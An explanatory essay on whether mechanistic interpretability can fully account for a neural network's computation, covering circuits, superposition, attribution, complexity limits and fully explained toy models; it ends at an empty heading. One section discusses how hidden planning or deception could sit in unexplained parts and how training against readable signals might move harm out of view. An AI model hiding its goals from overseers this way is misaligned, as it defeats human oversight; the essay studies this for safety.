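# Can developers give a complete accounting of where a learned system does its cognition?

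## What a complete account would have to say

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior by the computation inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network recalls a fact or closes a bracket. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that engineers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built.

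*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse engineering a transformer to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A patient enough engineer can finish the job for a compiled program, because it has a finite number of instructions and each belongs to some routine. It is an open question whether anyone can finish it for a trained network, so that every part of the computation has a known function, and much of the difficulty is in defining "finished".

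### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vector has 512 entries in the original 2017 transformer, whose sizes *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses as its running example. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

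A layer has two halves, and each begins by rescaling the vector. The first half consists of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Take the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At every position a head multiplies the vector by three matrices of weights to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. At the word "it", position *i*, the head compares its query with the key at each position *j* up to and including its own:

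score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key, 64 in the original model. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the head outputs the average of the values weighted by those fractions. If the keys at "chicken" and "road" match the query at "it", the head's output at "it" comes mostly from those two words.

The other half is the MLP block, also called the feedforward layer. It processes each position separately. One matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, a function sets the negative ones to zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 numbers in the middle is the output of a neuron. Numbers like these, which change with the input, are called activations, unlike the weights, which are the same for every input.

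Because each half adds its output to the running vector, that vector, called the residual stream, is at any point the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have written. Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer can therefore read what any earlier layer wrote, so the architecture doesn't separate one job from another. Many neurons also share the stream. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the vector's entries by about a hundred to one.

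An engineer can print every multiplication in this process for any sentence. The printout contains no purposes.

### Complete, as against counted or partly explained

To give a complete account of a network, developers would have to identify which parts solve which subproblems, leaving no computation that affects behaviour unassigned.

One is a count of operations. With the sizes above, the attention half of a layer takes about 1.05 million multiplications by weights for each token, and the MLP block takes about 2.1 million, or two thirds of the total. This excludes the comparison of queries with keys, which takes more work as the text gets longer. The shares are exact and sum to 100%, but they don't explain what the MLP block is for.

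The other is an explanation of one behaviour. OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are zero, then looked for the circuit, the small set of connected parts, behind particular skills. One circuit determines whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It uses two neurons in the first MLP block, which detect a quotation mark and its type, and a small part of one later attention layer, which finds the opening mark and copies its type forward. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This is about as good as any explanation of a single behaviour so far, but OpenAI adds that large parts of the same models' computation remain uninterpreted.

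A complete account would have to pass five tests. The simplest is coverage, which means that the account leaves nothing that affects behaviour unassigned. Another is faithfulness, which means that the parts it describes, run alone or in place of the original, reproduce what the network does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness by how far the circuit's output probabilities drift from the full model's and by how often the circuit gets the task right. A circuit can be faithful on one task while covering almost none of the network.

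Specificity requires that a part matter for the job the account assigns it, and not equally for everything else. If removing an attention head ruins a model's use of quotation marks, but also its arithmetic and French, "the quotation-mark head" is a bad name for it.

A complete account would also have to be unique, meaning that no rival account fits equally well. Rivals are easy to find. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with a detector for dog heads. The layer before it already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and together these predict a dog head so well that a simple statistical probe would find a "dog detector" one layer too early.

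The last test, and perhaps the hardest of the five, is usable length. A copy of the weights is complete and perfectly faithful but explains nothing, so an account must also be short enough for somebody to use. Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, while granting that the field has no watertight definition of it. He also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, which is why researchers use weaker ones. A commenter on the essay objected that the goal is impossible in principle because models take in much of the world's detail, and no person can hold it all. The commenter added that looking up only the detail needed for a given question doesn't help, because a sure answer still requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere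 in the network would overturn it. This objection is stronger against claims of certainty than against an account that many people, or machines, could check piece by piece, though such an account would still have to show that the pieces don't interact in ways nobody has looked at.

### What the parts might be

The obvious candidates for the parts in the definition are the architecture's components: heads, MLP blocks and neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A widely held explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for something, such as the text being in French. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the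 number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, since reading off one feature also picks up traces of others. If most features are absent on most inputs, the traces are few and the network can filter them out.

Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In another experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. Giving each input its own neurons takes two per input, so there were only enough for 20 inputs. Once the inputs were rare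 enough, every neuron took part in many of the calculations.

None of this proves that a polysemantic neuron in a large model is a sign of superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that such neurons also appear when features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Researchers disagree about how far large models rely on superposition. If they do, a complete account has to list something other than neurons, and that list may be much longer than a list of neurons. Anthropic researchers extracted over 30 million features from one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

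### Why the leftovers matter

An explanation of one behaviour may be enough to fix one fault. People who want a complete account mostly want it for safety. Elhage and colleagues argue that a full list of features would let researchers say that certain circuits do not exist in a network, and would help them catch "unknown unknowns", the problems that nobody thought to test for. Olah connects the same idea to claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every possible input, so good average results on test questions can't establish it, but researchers could at least go through a complete set of features one by one. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* criticises the plan of checking features one at a time because it relies on a strong version of the claim that networks are made of features, and argues that this version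 is probably untrue.

The essay *Lurking in the Noise* uses the story of a biologist to show what an incomplete account can miss. His model of a dangerous bacterium explains 90% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields, and he dismisses the other 10% as noise. None of the proteins he has tested works above 40 °C, so he sterilises his equipment at that temperature. The bacterium survives and kills him. The heat had unfolded a strand of RNA, which triggered the production of protective proteins, and this kind of folding was the source of the unexplained 10%. A commenter fairly objected that bacteria evolve to spread, not to kill, but the argument depends only on selection having acted on the whole organism, including the part the biologist had dismissed as noise.

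Training, likewise, adjusts all of a network's weights, whether or not anyone has a name for what they do. If it produces something the designers never intended, such as planning toward the network's own goal or a model of its overseers, that computation could be in parts nobody has labeled. The essay also warns that training a model until its readable parts look harmless may only move the harm into the parts nobody can read. It concludes that safety would require an understanding that accounts for the whole model, and that the field is far from having one.

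In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asks whether it would be enough to understand 90% of a model, 99%, or 99.99%. One reader proposed that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any computation hidden there. Others were doubtful. One said that no explanation so far captured more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny pieces of a model it was meant to explain. Another worried that unwanted computation could remain in the "understood" part, in the exact values of activations or in features that don't quite match their labels. The proposal deals with the missing 0.1%, but it works only if the labels on the other 99.9% are right, which a high coverage figure can't establish.

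### Dividing the work between two parts

Even if the parts have names, there is a problem with giving each one a percentage of the work, such as 30% for one head and 10% for one block. The problem arises even in a system with only two parts.

Suppose a network scores 100% on a task when parts A and B are both present, and 0% when both are removed. If either part alone is enough for the task, removing A doesn't change the score, so A's share of the work appears to be 0%. The same is true of B, so the shares sum to 0% even though the two parts perform the task. If the task needs both parts, removing either one lowers the score to 0%, so each part's share appears to be 100% and the shares sum to 200%.

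Chen and colleagues call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, after the elements of digital logic, and add a third, the ADDER, in which the contributions sum. They found all three in language models, where OR gates tend to join backup routes to the same function and AND gates tend to join different functions that a task needs together. They also consider the opposite experiment, starting with everything disabled and restoring one part at a time. Restoring A gives it a share of 100% in the OR network and 0% in the AND network. In general, they found that removal identifies complete AND gates but misses members of OR gates, and restoration does the reverse. Most searches for circuits work by removal, so the resulting accounts tend to omit backup parts.

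Game theory offers a rule whose shares always sum to the total. The Shapley value of a part is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts. For a set *N* of parts, where *V*(*S*) is the score with only the parts in *S* present, part *i* receives

φᵢ = (1/|*N*|) Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(|*N*| − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every set *S* that excludes *i*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the rule to individual neurons, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to split a head's importance among its query, key and value.

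Two parts can be added in only two orders. In the OR network, the first part added raises the score from 0 to 100% and the second adds nothing, so each part contributes 50% on average. In the AND network, the first part adds nothing and the second raises the score from 0 to 100%, so each part again averages 50%.

| Arrangement | Score with A alone | A's share by removal | Sum of removal shares | A's share by restoration | A's Shapley value |
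|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either suffices | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| AND: both needed | 0% | 100% | 200% | 0% | 50% |
| ADDER: equal halves | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is necessarily the same in every row. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which uses the rule to attribute a network's output to its units, notes that the Shapley value is the only way of sharing that meets four conditions of fairness. One of the standard conditions is that parts which contribute equally to every combination receive equal shares. A and B are interchangeable in all three networks, so the split is 50/50 however they are wired. But an engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know the wiring, because removing either part is enough in the AND network, while in the OR network she must remove both.

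The scores for all the combinations would preserve the difference. But two parts have four combinations and a hundred parts have about 10³⁰, so nobody will measure them all, and any practical figure compresses them by some rule. The scores can also depend on the method of removal. "Removing" a part can mean setting its output to zero, replacing it with noise, or substituting its output on a slightly altered text. A part's "share of the work" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a convention. In the table, part A of the OR network does 0%, 50% or 100% of the task, depending on the column.

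## What theory says about finding and shortening an account

Real models have far more parts than the two in the last example. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers with eight attention heads and one MLP block each, or 234 components. Any of the 2²³⁴ subsets of these components, about 3 × 10⁷⁰, could be the circuit for a given task. A computer that tested a billion subsets every second would need around 10⁵⁴ years to test them all.

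A search can be practical even when the number of candidates is huge. There are too many possible routes across a continent to count, but a phone finds the shortest in about a second. Every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so the program can discard most candidates without examining them. The search for circuits is practical only if it allows a similar shortcut.

### The cost of the search

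Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, looked for such shortcuts in multi-layer perceptrons, networks made entirely of layers like those in a transformer's MLP block. One version of the problem is to decide, given a network, a single input and a number *k*, whether some circuit of at most *k* neurons gives the network's output on that input. This is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves up to a harder class, Σ₂ᵖ, where even checking a proposed circuit is hard because one overlooked input can refute it. Many versions remain intractable for shallow networks, and accepting a circuit that is close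 to the smallest doesn't help much.

Less demanding requests take little computation. Suppose an engineer puts the 234 components in any order and deletes them from the front. The model gives its answer with nothing deleted and fails to with everything deleted, so some single deletion must break it. She can find such a deletion in about eight runs by halving the interval each time. The components left just before that deletion form a circuit that works and has at least one part it needs. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal and show that a program can find one in polynomial time, which means the work grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The circuit may still include any number of components it doesn't need.

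She could get rid of some by deleting parts one at a time until any further single deletion would break the circuit, which takes at most 27,495 runs for one input. The result may still contain a smaller working circuit. For example, if one head writes an error into the residual stream and another cancels it, deleting either head alone spoils the output, but deleting both changes nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which develops circuit searches with provable guarantees, proves that some of its own algorithms can miss circuits that contain no smaller working circuit.

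The hardness results all concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, including networks designed to defeat it. Training doesn't produce arbitrary networks, and Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained ones may have structure that makes the search easier. In chip design, programs routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems because real designs are nothing like the worst case. Whether the same is true of trained networks is an empirical question that the proofs can't settle.

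In practice, researchers narrow the search first. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive test of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The test ran all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts each, about 34 million trials. The result is exact for those 14 heads, but GPT-2 small has 144, and the exhaustive part of the search could not find a circuit that uses any of the other 130.

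Some hardness results matter more than others for a complete account. The account can include some components that a task doesn't need, so it doesn't require the smallest circuit for each task. But it has to hold on every input, and even checking that it does is hard.

### Whether only one account fits

Suppose the search succeeds. A different search might return a different circuit, and a single circuit might support two readings. Here is a network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1:

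*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)  *h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)  output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

One reader could say that *h*₁ counts the inputs that are on and the network subtracts two when both are on. Another could say that *h*₁ detects "*a* or *b*", *h*₂ detects "*a* and *b*", and the output is "or, but not and". Both descriptions fit all four possible inputs, but they give *h*₁ different roles.

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues measured how common such rivals are in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found 85 circuits that made no errors in a network that had learned exclusive-or, with an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network. Several algorithms passed the standard causal test, and the same algorithm could fit equally well in several parts of the network.

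These were toy models, but there are competing accounts of pretrained language models too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many rival circuits. If a model's score on a task is roughly the sum of contributions from the connections between its components, a circuit's score is the sum over the connections it keeps. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, which form so many subsets that some very different ones must have nearly the same total. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, that small difference doesn't change the answer. The proof assumes that contributions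 add up linearly, at least locally. To demonstrate this, the researchers found two circuits in GPT-2 that share 96 of their combined 2,351 connections and both get every example of a task right. But a circuit only had to prefer one name to another to be counted right, and circuits from another search method overlapped much more when they had to match the model's full output probabilities.

If two circuits in a network can each perform a task on their own, both exist, so a complete account lists both, just as it would list both inputs to an OR gate. Competing interpretations of the same parts are a bigger problem for a complete account, because developers have to choose between them.

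The usual way to choose is causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other person's name. To test the algorithm, the researchers also run the network on a sentence in which the first person named is the giver. They then copy the state of the part that supposedly holds the variable from that run into the run on the original sentence. If the algorithm is right, the network should now answer "Kristi". The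 score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The variable needn't sit in particular neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and then convert back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function at all, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

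- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can follow the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

The activations at any layer identify the input, so an unrestricted map can in effect recover both sentences, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select activations that produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

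The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, so the experiments are more worrying. The researchers used small neural networks as maps to match their algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The score was perfect at every size even before training, when the weights were random, although only the two largest models learn the task. With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained. Complicated maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm for a simpler task scored about 50% with every map the researchers tried, probably because even their most powerful map was too small for it.

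The obvious reply is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences do store variables this way, so linearity is an assumption about how a network stores information, and passing the test doesn't confirm that assumption.

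Linearity is not a sufficient safeguard either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a thought experiment about a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that registers the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) but connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. In the direction that controls the verb's number, singular is −0.5 and plural is +0.5. They then rotate the coordinates so that one new axis lies at 45° between this direction and the gender neuron. Swapping the new coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves both the gender neuron and the number direction by +1. The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if gender controlled number, though the model never uses the gender neuron. The researchers also found such "parasite" features in real models, in grammatical agreement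 and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient.

Another reply is to accept any account that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, rather than insist on a single one. Some differences between accounts are harmless anyway. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a change of coordinates, or an extra variable that contributes nothing, turns one faithful circuit into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. All of them learned the same general algorithm, but their representations varied with the random initialisation.

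Accepting several accounts is safe only if they agree wherever someone relies on them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a study that varied seven choices an analyst has to make, all within defensible limits, and found that the resulting circuits could not stand in for one another. If two accounts predict the same behaviour on every test so far but disagree about an untested input, anyone making a safety argument needs to know which is right.

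### How long an account has to be

A unique and correct account might still be too long to use. A complete account has to list every function the network computes, and superposition leaves room for so many features that the list might seem endless.

Computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) show this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network only has to rearrange *m* features in some fixed order. There are *m*! possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(*m*!) bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits, which requires at least 1,500 or so neurons if the network has 8-bit weights in a single square matrix. Representing which few features are active, without computing anything, takes only a number of neurons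 proportional to log *m*.

A similar counting argument applies to logical ANDs of pairs of features, such as "the text is in French and the tone is formal", and it still holds if the network is allowed some errors. In general, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* functions of these kinds. The MLP block described earlier has 2,048 neurons, so its limit is about 380,000 functions, ignoring constant factors.

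Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit, computing *m* pairwise ANDs with about √*m* · log *m* neurons. They describe concurrent work by Hänni and colleagues as needing about *m*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithms, so *n* neurons would compute roughly *n*^1.5 functions. But Hänni and colleagues showed that networks with random weights are likely to emulate their construction, which makes it more plausible that real models do something similar.

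These bounds apply to particular families of functions, and the constructions assume that only a few features are active at a time. Shi and colleagues, comparing the published bounds, note that the number of neurons required also depends on how the inputs are encoded and whether the outputs have to feed further computation. The definition of an error also matters. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, analysed a single layer that computes logical functions of random sparse inputs. They found that making every output correct with high probability can take fewer dimensions than driving the expected number of errors to zero, because a layer that is nearly always right can, on rare occasions, get many outputs wrong at once.

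The bounds put a practical limit on the length of an account, because the number of functions can't greatly exceed the number of weights. But the list of functions could still be nearly as long as the list of weights. By Adler and Shavit's formula, a network with a trillion weights could compute tens or hundreds of billions of functions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think this kind of mismatch means the whole project will fail. They argue that researchers want to reduce an advanced model's terabytes of weights to an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory, perhaps a kilobyte or a paragraph, which is a compression of a billion to one. If that were possible, they reason, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They add that a summary keeps the general pattern but loses the unusual cases, where much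 of the risk lies.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) similarly proves that any explanation simpler than the model must make some error. "Simpler" here means having lower Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour. That program could be much shorter than the file of weights, which may be highly redundant, and the unavoidable error could be tiny. The theorem rules out a perfect one-paragraph explanation, but it doesn't show that a perfect explanation must be anywhere near a terabyte long.

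Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model gives to the correct output *y* for input *x*, and let *C*(*y*|*x*) be the length of the shortest program that turns *x* into *y*. If ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation, then, up to a constant and a small logarithmic term,

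−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + ℓ ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*)

Anyone who has the explanation can recompute the model's probabilities and use them to encode *y* in about −log *Q* bits. The explanation and the code together form a program for *y*, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. If the task is complex and the model is good at it, the explanation must therefore be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should plan on explanations that are never completely faithful.

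The inequality is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A program can produce *y* by printing it, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is never much larger than *y* itself, and for a one-page answer the required explanation is at most about a page. The argument is stronger when one explanation has to cover many answers. If a model has memorised a million unrelated facts of 20 bits each, a faithful explanation of it needs about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, which is far more than anyone can hold in mind but easy to store on a phone.

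The reply to the earlier objection that no person can hold all of a model's detail also applies to the compression argument. People can search a long account, and machines can check it. Adolfi and colleagues likewise want circuits that people can query efficiently. Suzuki and Wang consider explanations that are long but regular, and argue that any regularity would allow a shorter version, which their theorem excludes. Their argument doesn't rule out a long account that is irregular but well organised. Nobody can shorten a dictionary to a paragraph, but a reader can still look up one word without reading the rest. A long account could also keep the unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a summary to lose.

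Looking things up still can't establish that a model never does something. A machine would have to check that claim, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an idea of how far such checking has progressed. Ladner and Althoff worked with replacement networks, which imitate part of a model using readable features. For a given sentence, they built a region of activations that covers every version made by swapping words for synonyms. A program then proved an upper limit on how far the replacement could differ from the original anywhere in that region.

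On GPT-2 the method produced guarantees at every layer, but most were weak. At layer 1 the typical guaranteed error was below 1 on any entry of the vector, about as much as the synonyms themselves changed the model's activations. The guarantees were worse at later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so overly conservative bounds were not the only reason. Retraining one replacement to make it easier to verify cut the guaranteed error by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20, whatever the synonyms, for only two or three of the 20 most active features on a sentence. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

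The verifiers can't yet handle a whole model. Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region at each layer from sampled inputs, instead of following one region through every layer. An error at layer 1 changes layer 2's input, and the separate guarantees don't bound how much such errors build up by the last layer.

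## Small networks that have been explained in full

When a network has only a few thousand possible inputs, it is easy to check an explanation of it against all of them. Researchers who want a complete explanation have therefore started with networks that do one small sum or comparison.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 weights. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

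The trained network turns the numbers into angles, combines them and reads off the answer. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 would go like this:

1. Each hour is worth 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. The identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar one for the sine, give the sine and cosine of the total. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
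3. Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos(60° − 30° × *c*). The right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

That margin is small, and with 113 numbers it would be much smaller, because the next-highest score would be 0.998. The network widens the margin by doing the calculation at several frequencies and adding the scores. If each hour on the small clock is 150° instead of 30°, the answer 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 now score −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, 2 scores 2 and the next-highest score is 1. The real network uses five frequencies, in which a step of one is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn.

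Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The matrix that converts neuron activations into output scores consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and the rest amounts to under 0.55% of its size. Five coefficients, one per frequency, reproduce 95% of the variation in 1.4 million output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in a single frequency accounts for at least 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, the error measure used in training, by 3%. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut the loss by 70%.

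This is excellent evidence of faithfulness, but the explanation covers slightly less than the full reverse engineering that Nanda and colleagues announce. No such formula fits the other 79 neurons as well. What the formulas leave out also affects behaviour slightly, since the network does better without it. And the formulas describe what the neurons output, but they don't show how a neuron multiplies one cosine by another when it can only add up its inputs and set negative totals to zero.

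The account revealed progress that ordinary testing would have missed. The network first memorised its training questions. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, it built the general method, while its results on unseen questions stayed poor. For much of that time, it contained a mostly finished circuit that nobody could have detected from its answers. Its results on unseen questions improved suddenly only when training removed the memorised answers.

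### Clocks, pizzas and logarithms

Other networks add differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza, which needs no multiplication. It places both numbers on the circle and finds their midpoint. On the small clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 7. The midpoint of 2 and 12, which also add up to 2, lies towards 1, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the line gives the answer. The lines for the different answers cut the disc into slices, like a pizza.

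The MLP block has to recognise the line whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. This requires an absolute value, which two neurons can compute: |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the disc, which is on every line and therefore doesn't identify the sum. With 113 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually further from opposite at another.

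Small changes in a network's width or attention strength can switch it abruptly from one method to the other, and many networks run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which reviews this work, adds that one-layer MLPs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. The 2023 account correctly described the network it examined but does not describe how networks add in general, so a complete account of another network requires examining that network too.

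Researchers have also extended the method to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) took it from modular addition to mathematical groups in general. Multiplication modulo a prime took longer to explain, because the usual analysis showed the network using every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent messiness to the analysis. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 4 and 5 are the fourth and fifth powers, their product is the ninth. The powers repeat every six, so the ninth equals the third, which is 6. (Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.) The networks also multiply by adding exponents, which wrap around like the hours on a clock. In coordinates based on exponents, a few frequencies were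 enough to describe the computation, and the neurons fell into neat groups. When an analysis leaves much of a network unexplained, the reason may therefore only be a poor choice of coordinates.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof is stricter than ablation, which shows how a network behaves when a researcher changes it in particular ways. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations to prove that a network's accuracy can't be below a certain figure.

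Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The explanation of how they work is short. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. Even if the input is 20, 19, 19, 19, the 20 gets 53% of the attention.

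To turn this into a proof, they wrote programs that read a network's weights and calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does. Wherever the explanation leaves out a part of the network, the program has to use the worst case for that part. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof and a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

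| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's division into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on the size of each number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | As above, but with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

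The cubic proof saves so much work because the head's output is a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them, so the program checks only the simpler ones. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of arithmetic, but the better one uses the fact that some parts of the network barely vary with some of their inputs, which doubles the guarantee.

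Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a comparison of ways to judge explanations, recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together and works on explanations from any source. Yet people understand this network about as well as any transformer, and the proofs that rely most on that understanding guarantee only 70% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

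### Why small errors ruin the guarantee

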